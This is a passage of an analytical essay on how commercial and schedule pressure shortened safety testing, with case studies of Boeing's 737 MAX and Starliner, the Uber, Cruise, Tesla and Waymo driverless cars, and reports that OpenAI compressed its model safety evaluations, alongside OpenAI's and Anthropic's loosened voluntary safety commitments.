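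More testing time probably would not have revealed the fault if Boeing had spent it on ordinary flights. Airlines flew the MAX for 17 months before the first crash, so a few test aircraft flying for another six months would have been unlikely to encounter a failed sensor by chance. Simulating a failed sensor, with all the alarms it sets off and ordinary airline crews at the controls, would have taken days or weeks.

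Companies also have to fix the problems that tests reveal. Boeing already had the ten-second result in 2012. In July 2015, it also tested the software for a warning that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but failed to notice that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, when airlines were already flying the aircraft, and planned to correct it in 2020. More than 80% of the fleet lacked a working warning.

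The documents therefore support the narrower claim that Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training gave its staff a reason to make MCAS look minor, and that MCAS got fewer tests and fewer questions because it looked minor.

### A spacecraft with the wrong time

Starliner is closer to the station company's AI, since it must find the International Space Station and dock with it by itself. In 2014, NASA awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion to develop the capsule and carry astronauts. SpaceX received a similar contract worth up to $2.6 billion. NASA had traditionally repaid its contractors' costs and added a fee, but these were fixed-price contracts, under which NASA pays an agreed sum for agreed results and the company pays for any overruns. Each extra test therefore reduces the company's profit.

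Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on 20 December 2019. After a joint review with Boeing, NASA explained that a coding error had made the capsule copy the time from its rocket too early, before the rocket had set the correct launch time. Starliner's clock was about 11 hours wrong as a result. After separating from the rocket, the capsule missed the engine firing that would have put it on course for the International Space Station, and used up propellant on manoeuvres meant for a different part of the mission. It never reached the station and landed two days later.

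The error led Boeing and NASA to check the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a second fault in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from the service module, which holds most of the thrusters. The two separate before re-entry and could have collided, but engineers sent up a correction in time. According to R&D World, NASA's safety panel warned in 2020 that the flight "could have resulted in the loss of the vehicle".

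Boeing had tested the software in segments. John Mulholland, who ran the programme, told reporters in February 2020 that one test had covered the launch but stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. The test therefore didn't show how the wrong clock would affect the rest of the flight. He accepted that a longer run would have revealed the error. A continuous test from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and his team had thought it more sensible to test the mission in parts. He denied that cost played any part in that decision.

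The joint review produced 61 corrective actions, including better end-to-end tests and simulators closer to the real spacecraft. This is the clearest case at Boeing of a missing test that would have found the fault, and the test would have taken only about a day longer. The evidence that Boeing left it out to save money is much weaker. A fixed price gave Boeing a motive to economise, but the contract can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX worked under the same kind. SpaceX lost a Crew Dragon capsule in an explosion during a ground test in April 2019, with nobody aboard, then corrected the fault and was carrying astronauts by 2020.

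### Five years of being nearly ready

Boeing repeated the uncrewed flight in May 2022. Starliner docked this time, but some of its thrusters failed, as they had in 2019. Boeing and NASA still judged it ready to carry people, according to Payload, and the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024.

Five of the 28 thrusters on the service module failed as Starliner approached the station. The spacecraft could no longer move forward, and Wilmore had to fly it by hand until controllers got four of the thrusters working again. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the propulsion system leaked. NASA had planned a stay of 8 to 14 days but kept Starliner at the station for months and brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

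Boeing had said in August 2024 that it remained confident Starliner could bring the astronauts back. Starliner did land safely, but during the descent another thruster failed, this time on the crew capsule, leaving no backup for one direction of control. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that investigators concluded losing the remaining thruster would have meant the loss of a crew.

NASA published the investigators' report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. Investigators named three root causes. NASA's "hands-off" contract had left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering and relied on subcontractors without supervising them closely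 enough. NASA's commercial crew programme had put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigour.

Profit does not fully explain the third cause, which is that NASA, the customer, was in a hurry too. It wanted two companies able to carry astronauts so that it would not depend on one. According to Aerospace America, this wish at times overrode technical concerns. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said witnesses had routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Some staff felt they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.

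Investigators also documented pressure from the schedule. Although Starliner was years late, its engineers spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch date. According to the report, as quoted by SpaceQ (2026), this "persistent proximity to launch" tired the workforce and restricted what it did to reduce risk. A team that expects to fly in four months won't start a test that takes eight, even if the launch later slips by a year. Starliner's engineers could repeatedly lose the chance to run long tests this way, without anyone cancelling one.

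So more time alone had not revealed why the thrusters failed. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits they were qualified for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating.

Boeing could have run a more realistic ground test before launch, and it might have helped. After the failures, engineers at White Sands in New Mexico fired a thruster built for a later Starliner under conditions like those of the flight (NASA, 2024). Investigators later listed deformed Teflon seals, which restricted the flow of oxidiser, among the probable causes. But the problem is still hard, and Spaceflight Now (2026) reported in June that overheating in the "doghouses", the structures that hold the thrusters, remained an obstacle to the next flight.

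In its public statement, Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and changed its culture in line with the report.

### Did anyone decide to take the risk?

In the models of the station company, directors compare the cost of delay with the expected loss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation of how organisations come to accept danger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in these joints on earlier flights. At first they treated the damage as a departure from the design. But because the shuttle kept returning safely, they began to treat it as an acceptable risk within limits, which they gradually widened. Vaughan called this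 the normalisation of deviance.

She argued that managers mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly risk lives to keep a schedule. In her account, deadlines and tight budgets had become such an ordinary part of the work that nobody saw the launch as a choice between money and safety.

Starliner's thrusters fit this description well. They failed on two flights, and the capsule landed both times. Isaacman said that earlier investigations had often stopped short of the direct cause or had "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". In the launch-date formula, this kind of drift lowers p, the managers' estimate of the risk, even though the spacecraft is no safer. The station company's managers skip live testing altogether once they halve their estimate.

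The 737 MAX fits this pattern less well. MCAS was new, so before the first crash Boeing had no failures in service to get used to. Engineers did repeat the ten-second result in one document after another without acting on it, which looks like drift on a small scale. But in 2013 staff also wrote that presenting MCAS as new could bring more certification work and training, and they deliberately chose not to present it that way, even if nobody involved thought this would endanger passengers.

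Poor engineering is also a separate explanation. Both Starliner's clock and the MAX's sensor warning had software faults that Boeing's tests missed, and engineers with no deadline make such mistakes too. Commercial pressure matters more for what happened after engineers had found a problem. Engineers found both the ten-second reaction and the overheating thrusters years before they could harm anyone.

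### What Boeing saved and what it paid

Nobody can say exactly what the missing tests would have cost, but the orders of magnitude are clear.

| | What Boeing avoided | What it later cost Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | $200 million to $391 million in discounts to Southwest, and 2,000 hours of testing | About $20 billion directly, by the estimate that Carlsmith cited |
| Starliner, 2019 | One continuous software test of about 25 hours | A $410 million charge to cover a second uncrewed flight |

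Boeing's loss on the MAX was at least 50 times the largest discount. On these figures, avoiding simulator training made financial sense for Boeing only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than two percentage points. The true saving was larger, because other airlines also valued the shorter training and some might have switched to Airbus if the MAX had been delayed. If avoiding simulator training was worth $2 billion in total, that limit rises to ten percentage points.

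Unlike the station company, Boeing was large enough to pay for the harm, so limited liability did not cap its losses. The US Transportation Department then valued preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which puts the 346 deaths at about $3.5 billion, far less than Boeing's own loss. A company that cared only about its own money should have run the missing simulator test. Boeing did not run it, which suggests that its staff badly underestimated the risk, or that the people making the decisions had more to gain from meeting the schedule than the company did.

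The same is true of Starliner's clock. If a continuous test had cost $1 million, even a 1-in-400 chance of saving the flight would have justified it. Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on the programme by early 2025, though most of that came from other problems and years of delay.

Boeing has also lost work to SpaceX. In November 2025, NASA cut its order from six operational Starliner flights to four, the first of them without a crew. In May 2026, NASA announced that it would buy six more missions from SpaceX, partly because of Boeing's delays. Spaceflight Now reported a month later that Starliner had no date for its next flight, which could be as much as a year away. The space station it was built to serve may retire as early as 2030.

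## Did driverless cars reach the road too early, or too late?

Boeing could have run its missing tests in a simulator without putting anyone at risk. A company that builds driverless cars can also do much of its testing in simulation and on private tracks, but eventually it has to test the car among cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians who may cross anywhere. These people have not agreed to take part and may not know that a car near them is being tested, whereas a space station's crew would at least know that an AI was running the air supply under supervision.

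Longer testing on public roads can itself cause deaths. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about three deaths on average over the 275 million miles in RAND's smallest test. Regulators have to weigh the harm a test may do against the harm it may prevent later.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The test drive was supervised, with an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's records. The times below come from its report, *Collision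 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
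| 1.2 | It changed to "bicycle" again, directly in the car's path, and a one-second block on braking began |
| 0.2 | The block ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no continuous record of her crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing that way.

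Uber had added the one-second block because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the block, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests in Britain supported the result. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had changed their radar's frequency and could leave Volvo's system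 on.

On the night of the crash, Herzberg's safety therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

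Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber had a camera facing each operator but rarely checked the footage. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

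### What the records say about Uber's deadlines

Uber told the NTSB that it removed the second operator so that it could run more test cars. It added that a new tablet had made the recording job simpler. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with each pair of drivers. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites New York Times findings that some employees had objected on safety grounds and that Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by that December.

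Uber's reason for restricting the braking is harder to establish. In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. It reported that managers were planning to take Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for a ride around April and hold a public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017, a product document limited the demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

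Some employees thought managers wanted a smooth ride to impress Khosrowshahi. But the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator and other drivers weren't paying attention. Other employees blamed confusion between teams. The timing is suspicious, but the NTSB did not list the planned rides among the causes of the crash.

Uber also rewarded speed. It conceded in its safety report that measuring progress by miles driven without human help had created "perverse incentives", since operators might hesitate to take over. Some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them. Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that a manager in the division warned executives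 about safety problems days before the crash.

Uber did a lot of live testing, but it got more miles from each operator by making the tests less safe. The launch-date formula assumes that every month of testing lowers the risk and harms nobody, which was untrue in Tempe.

### Cruise's growth targets and its crash in San Francisco

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), was running an unsupervised service by 2022 and began charging for night-time rides in San Francisco that June. In September, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that Cruise aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025 and would enter Phoenix and Austin within 90 days, according to Insurance Journal (2022). He also planned to double or triple the San Francisco fleet by the end of the year; at the time, it had up to 70 cars on the road at once. He later promised investors several more cities in 2023,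 according to Insider Monkey's *General Motors Company (NYSE:GM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, according to Fortune (2023). That is about $210 million a month, more than ten times the station company's delay cost. Insiders told Bloomberg that Vogt had pushed the company to grow too fast, and that two incidents in San Francisco in June 2022 had made some managers question expanding to more cities. Vogt did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

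On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the taxi's software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, moving forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Pulling over makes sense after another car scrapes a door, because it clears the lane. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have realised that someone could be under the car.

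Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had informed the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at those meetings, but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly at three of them. Staff intended to let the "video speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with the main regulators. They were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. The video they showed journalists stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

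California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the day GM reported its quarterly earnings. In its order, the department accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the car had moved after the impact and of playing only part of the video. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed Cruise's staff but no regulators, could not determine which video the department had seen. Cruise recalled its cars, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

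Vogt resigned that November. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, and Fortune (2025) put the expected saving at $1 billion a year. Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether Cruise's cars were safe, so its report doesn't show whether the growth targets had reduced testing. The targets and the software error are both on record, but no document links them. Engineers could have found the error with a dummy on a test track if someone had thought of a collision that began with a different car.

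### How Waymo and Tesla removed the driver

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had a rich parent company to fund a slow, staged rollout. It spent years testing with safety drivers, started a commercial service near Phoenix in 2018, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in 2020. It then repeated the process in other cities.

Tesla's customers, by contrast, have done much of its supervised driving. They buy Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives the car while the customer watches the road. In June 2025, Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin to invited passengers, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. About seven months later, in January 2026, it began giving some rides with no monitor aboard.

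Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that when the deadline passed, it was operating only in Austin, apart from a ride service with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The missed target is mild evidence that Tesla holds back when its cars aren't ready, even if Musk has promised a faster rollout.

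Companies must report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The news site Electrek estimated the Tesla mileage in the table from Tesla's published figures for the later period. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports Electrek's estimate, the Waymo rate and the first human benchmark.

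| Drivers | Miles driven | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, July to November 2025 | about 500,000 | 55,000 |
| Tesla robotaxis, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Waymo, with nobody at the wheel | 127 million | 98,000 |
| Average American driver, by Tesla's figure | not given | 229,000 |
| American drivers, crashes reported to police | not given | 500,000 |

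On these figures, Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as the average driver, but the comparison is probably skewed because robotaxi companies report small bumps that human drivers never mention. One of Tesla's 14 crashes involved a bus and a stationary robotaxi. The same comparison would make Waymo's cars more than twice as dangerous as human drivers, while Waymo's own figures for Atlanta show 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

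Comparing the two companies with each other is fairer, though they drive in different places. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about eight crashes in 800,000 miles. Chance alone would produce 14 or more at that rate about one time in 25, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Tesla also had safety monitors to prevent crashes for almost all of that distance, while Waymo's cars had nobody at the wheel.

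The crash reports come from the companies too. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage, then changed the report months later to show that someone had gone to hospital. Until 2026, Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the newly published descriptions suggest that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. One drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence after the safety monitor had asked for help, so a human fallback can introduce errors of its own.

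Tesla also says that its customers' cars have nine times fewer major collisions when using Full Self-Driving than human drivers do. Those cars have a driver ready to correct the software, so the figure can't show how the software would perform alone. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed from January to September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. But in Tesla's reports, city driving also rose from 36% to 42% of the total. City driving is harder than motorway driving, so the overall record could have worsened even if the software didn't.

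Waymo has also had failures. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars whose software had let them run into gates, chains and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. It issued another recall that December because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and NHTSA reported minor injuries.

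NHTSA began looking into Tesla's robotaxis within weeks of their launch, after videos showed one on the wrong side of the road. In September 2026, it opened an examination of the Cybercab, which is designed without a steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA wants to know how Tesla certified the Cybercab, according to Gastelu (2026), in *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)'s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* notes that Tesla had already begun offering Cybercab rides in Austin.

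The best-known court verdict concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver was supposed to be watching the road but had been reaching for his phone, so the verdict shows that a company can be held partly responsible even when a person is required to supervise the system.

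### The case for launching before the cars are nearly perfect

The NTSB told a Senate committee that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. If driverless cars can prevent some of those deaths, waiting for better ones will let people die who could have been saved.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They compared three rules, which would allow driverless cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They simulated each rule in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In nearly all of them, the 10% rule saved the most lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

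A rough calculation shows where such large savings could come from. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of all driving, replacing average drivers who would cause about 3,660 deaths a year on those miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save about 3,300. If early use helps engineers build the 90% safer car three years sooner, that saves nearly 10,000 lives. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning faster rather than from the first cars being slightly safer than people.

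Cars in service meet situations that their designers left out. Waymo's cars, for example, collided with gates and chains, and the company could correct the software across its fleet. But driving on public roads doesn't guarantee that a company will learn. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route 50,000 times among people crossing outside crosswalks, and the software still didn't properly account for them. Uber changed this within months of the crash. In its own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

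A company can also learn a good deal from shadow mode and supervised operation, without removing the driver. The extra risk of an early launch is justified only if the company learns something from it that it could not learn from these methods.

### What the calculation leaves out

The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Herzberg had no share in Uber's profits and no say in the test. The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A careful, sober driver who switches to a driverless car 10% safer than the average driver could be in more danger.

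Supporters of early launch can point out that society already lets teenagers learn to drive on public roads, even though they put pedestrians at risk while they improve. But a software fault can be in every car of a fleet, whereas a teenager's mistake is limited to one car. Companies can also earn more by cutting testing short, an incentive that a teenager's parents don't have.

Counting only total lives can justify even more than Kalra and Groves proposed. Suppose the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers. In the rough calculation, they would cause about 1,800 extra deaths over five years, but deploying them would offset those deaths if it brought cars 90% safer than human drivers to the road seven months sooner. All three of RAND's rules exclude the more dangerous cars. Someone who finds the trade unacceptable must think it matters who dies and who chose the risk, as well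 as how many die.

A bad crash can also delay development. Uber stopped road testing everywhere for nine months after Herzberg's death, and Cruise's business ended about 14 months after California suspended its permit. If public anger delayed the 90% car by a year, about 3,300 more people would die, as many as the 10% car would save in nine years. Cruise's case suggests that openness matters too, since the authorities punished it for what it failed to tell them as well as for the crash.

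The 10% rule is also hard to apply, because nobody could confirm such a small advantage in advance. By RAND's earlier estimates, confirming it in death rates would take between 11 billion and 215 billion miles of driving. A regulator would have to rely on simulation, minor crashes and the company's own judgement, and Uber and Cruise are reasons to be wary of a company's judgement. A much larger advantage is easier to confirm, at least for injuries, as Waymo's Atlanta figures show.

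Uber put its cars on the road too early, given the safeguards it had. Waymo's record makes it plausible that expanding faster now would prevent injuries. But that record comes from cars developed over more than a decade, so it can't be used to judge whether Waymo should have removed its drivers several years earlier, when its software was less capable.

### Would the argument work for the station company?

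The case for early launch is strongest when the present situation is deadly, failures are small and separate, the company learns quickly, and it can easily withdraw the system. Driverless cars meet these conditions fairly well, and much better than the station company does.

Human controllers already run the station. If they do so safely, delaying the AI reduces the company's revenue but kills nobody. Suppose instead that they had a 0.1% chance of losing the station each month, and that the AI would remove that danger while adding its own residual risk. With $10 billion at stake, each month of delay would then cost society another $10 million, and the best test length for society would fall from 23 months to 19. The company's preferred 6.9 months would be justified only if the monthly risk under human control were 0.8%, or about 9% a year, which is high enough that the owners should probably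 bring the crew home.

A fatal car crash usually kills one or a few people, and the rest of the fleet survives. If the station's $10 billion of harm came as 1,000 separate accidents costing $10 million each, the company could stop after the first few, and its $2 billion would cover up to 200 of them. But one accident at the station could do all the harm at once. Cars can lose some of this advantage if a faulty update reaches a whole fleet overnight, which is a reason to send updates to a few cars first.

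Learning is slow with only one station. If 2,000 taxis each drive for 12 hours a day, they gather 24,000 hours of experience daily, and the station would need 2.7 years to gather as much. The taxis also drive on different streets and in different weather, while the station's AI mostly works with the same cabins and pumps. The company could gather nearly all of this experience in shadow mode or supervised operation, so it would learn little more by launching early.

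Uber could keep its cars in the garage the day after the crash. A moving car can usually pull over and stop, though Cruise's crash shows that even pulling over can be dangerous. But the station's air supply has to keep running, so the company can withdraw the AI only if trained controllers are ready to take over. Keeping them ready would meet the condition, but the AI would still be supervised, and the company would have to postpone the unsupervised service that earns the $20 million a month.

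The company could still reasonably argue for launching the AI early in a smaller role, such as running the cabin lights. If the AI made a mistake, the crew could use torches while ground controllers switched it off.

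## Have AI laboratories shortened their tests in order to release sooner?

An AI laboratory can start small more easily than the station company, by offering a model to a few customers first. But its testers have more to check, because a general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Since 2024, some testers have complained that they get too little time for this work. Most of the public testimony concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

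### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its new flagship model, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post described how the company had tested it. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. It had also written a procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use that procedure.

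Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. The testers then compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

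A member of the team that ran the tests gave the Post a milder account. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though he conceded that it was "not the best way to do it". His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, but said it would allow more time in future.

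The fallback answers part of the criticism, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. It would not have helped with a fault that takes longer than a week to find. Neither account contradicts the claim that OpenAI's leaders chose the date before they had the test results. In the launch-date formula, a company sets the date by working out how much testing is worth its cost, whereas GPT-4o's testers had to fit their work to a date already chosen.

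The employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, so this is evidence that the testing was rushed, not that the release was dangerous. Other tests may have been rushed too. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates.

OpenAI also took until August to publish its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, again before publishing the safety report. A late report doesn't mean that the tests were late, but it does mean that people are already using the model before outsiders can read about the tests and judge them.

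### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported similar complaints from more people. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months.

Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had up to six months to test it. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person familiar with the testing said the testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. This is probably the most important detail in the Financial Times report, because a test lasting a few days could have missed those capabilities.

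A person involved in testing o3, a model that OpenAI was about to release, attributed the shorter tests to demand. OpenAI tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, this person said, but now "they want it out faster". In the formula, this demand raises the delay cost. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also points to competition from Google, Meta and xAI, and TechBriefly mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

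OpenAI has sometimes stated how long outside experts had access to its models. For the first o1 models, released in September 2024, OpenAI gave these experts a series of unfinished versions from early August to mid-September.

| Model | Who was testing | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Safety testers | Up to six months | Windows Central |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own team | One week | Sun Journal |
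| First o1 models, September 2024 | Outside experts | About six weeks | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | Some of the testers | Less than a week | Windows Central |

These periods cover different kinds of testing. OpenAI's own team spent its week on one set of tests for catastrophic risks, while the experts testing o1 could explore whatever they thought might go wrong. Some testers of o3 may have had longer than others. The o1 row also breaks the downward trend, and there are too few comparable dates to extend the trend through 2026. The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests therefore comes mainly from the eight people who described the change, though OpenAI did not deny it.

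The company replied that it needed less time because it had automated many of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator. Automation is a fair reason for a shorter test, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. In the formula, automation raises *k*, the rate at which testing lowers the risk.

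But a large increase in *k* justifies a smaller cut in testing time than one might expect. If each month of live testing lowered the risk twenty times as fast, the station company's cheapest test would shorten from 6.9 months to 1.8, and it would launch with a risk of 0.5% instead of 10%. Testing would have to work more than 300 times as fast for six days to be the cheapest length. OpenAI's costs and risks are different, but automation speeds up answering questions that somebody has already thought to ask, and helps less in uncovering the kind of surprise that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

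Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an intermediate version of a model, and then released a later one. OpenAI maintains that such checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That may be true, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a small change can introduce a fault that the old evidence does not cover. GPT-4o's fallback plan avoided this problem because the team had tested the version held in reserve.

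The other complaint was about fine-tuning. Testers can give a model extra training in a dangerous subject to find out how much it could help a determined criminal. This takes time and specialist data. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small model released in early 2025, OpenAI reported such a result only for the older GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment to these tests. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

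### Safety promises that depend on rivals

When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its own rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

Under the April 2025 update, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Before doing so, it promises to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once criminals can use an equally capable model without them.

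Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its rules more sharply in February 2026. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

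Both companies assume that a rival will go ahead whatever they do, and Tan's model is based on a similar assumption. The assumption has some merit, but in Gan's model even a pause by a single developer reduced the danger somewhat. Critics can also object that the clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Anthropic's condition may rarely hold, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep overtaking each other.

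Anthropic's old pledge also had a weakness, because the company had made the promise to itself and could delete it. It did so before any outsider could find out whether it would have kept the promise when that would cost billions of dollars.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts put competition between developers, and the unsafe releases it may cause, among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies. The experts thought practical countermeasures would bring the chance below 10%, but they did not expect the same for the risk from dangerous AI capabilities.

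### When a test reaches real systems

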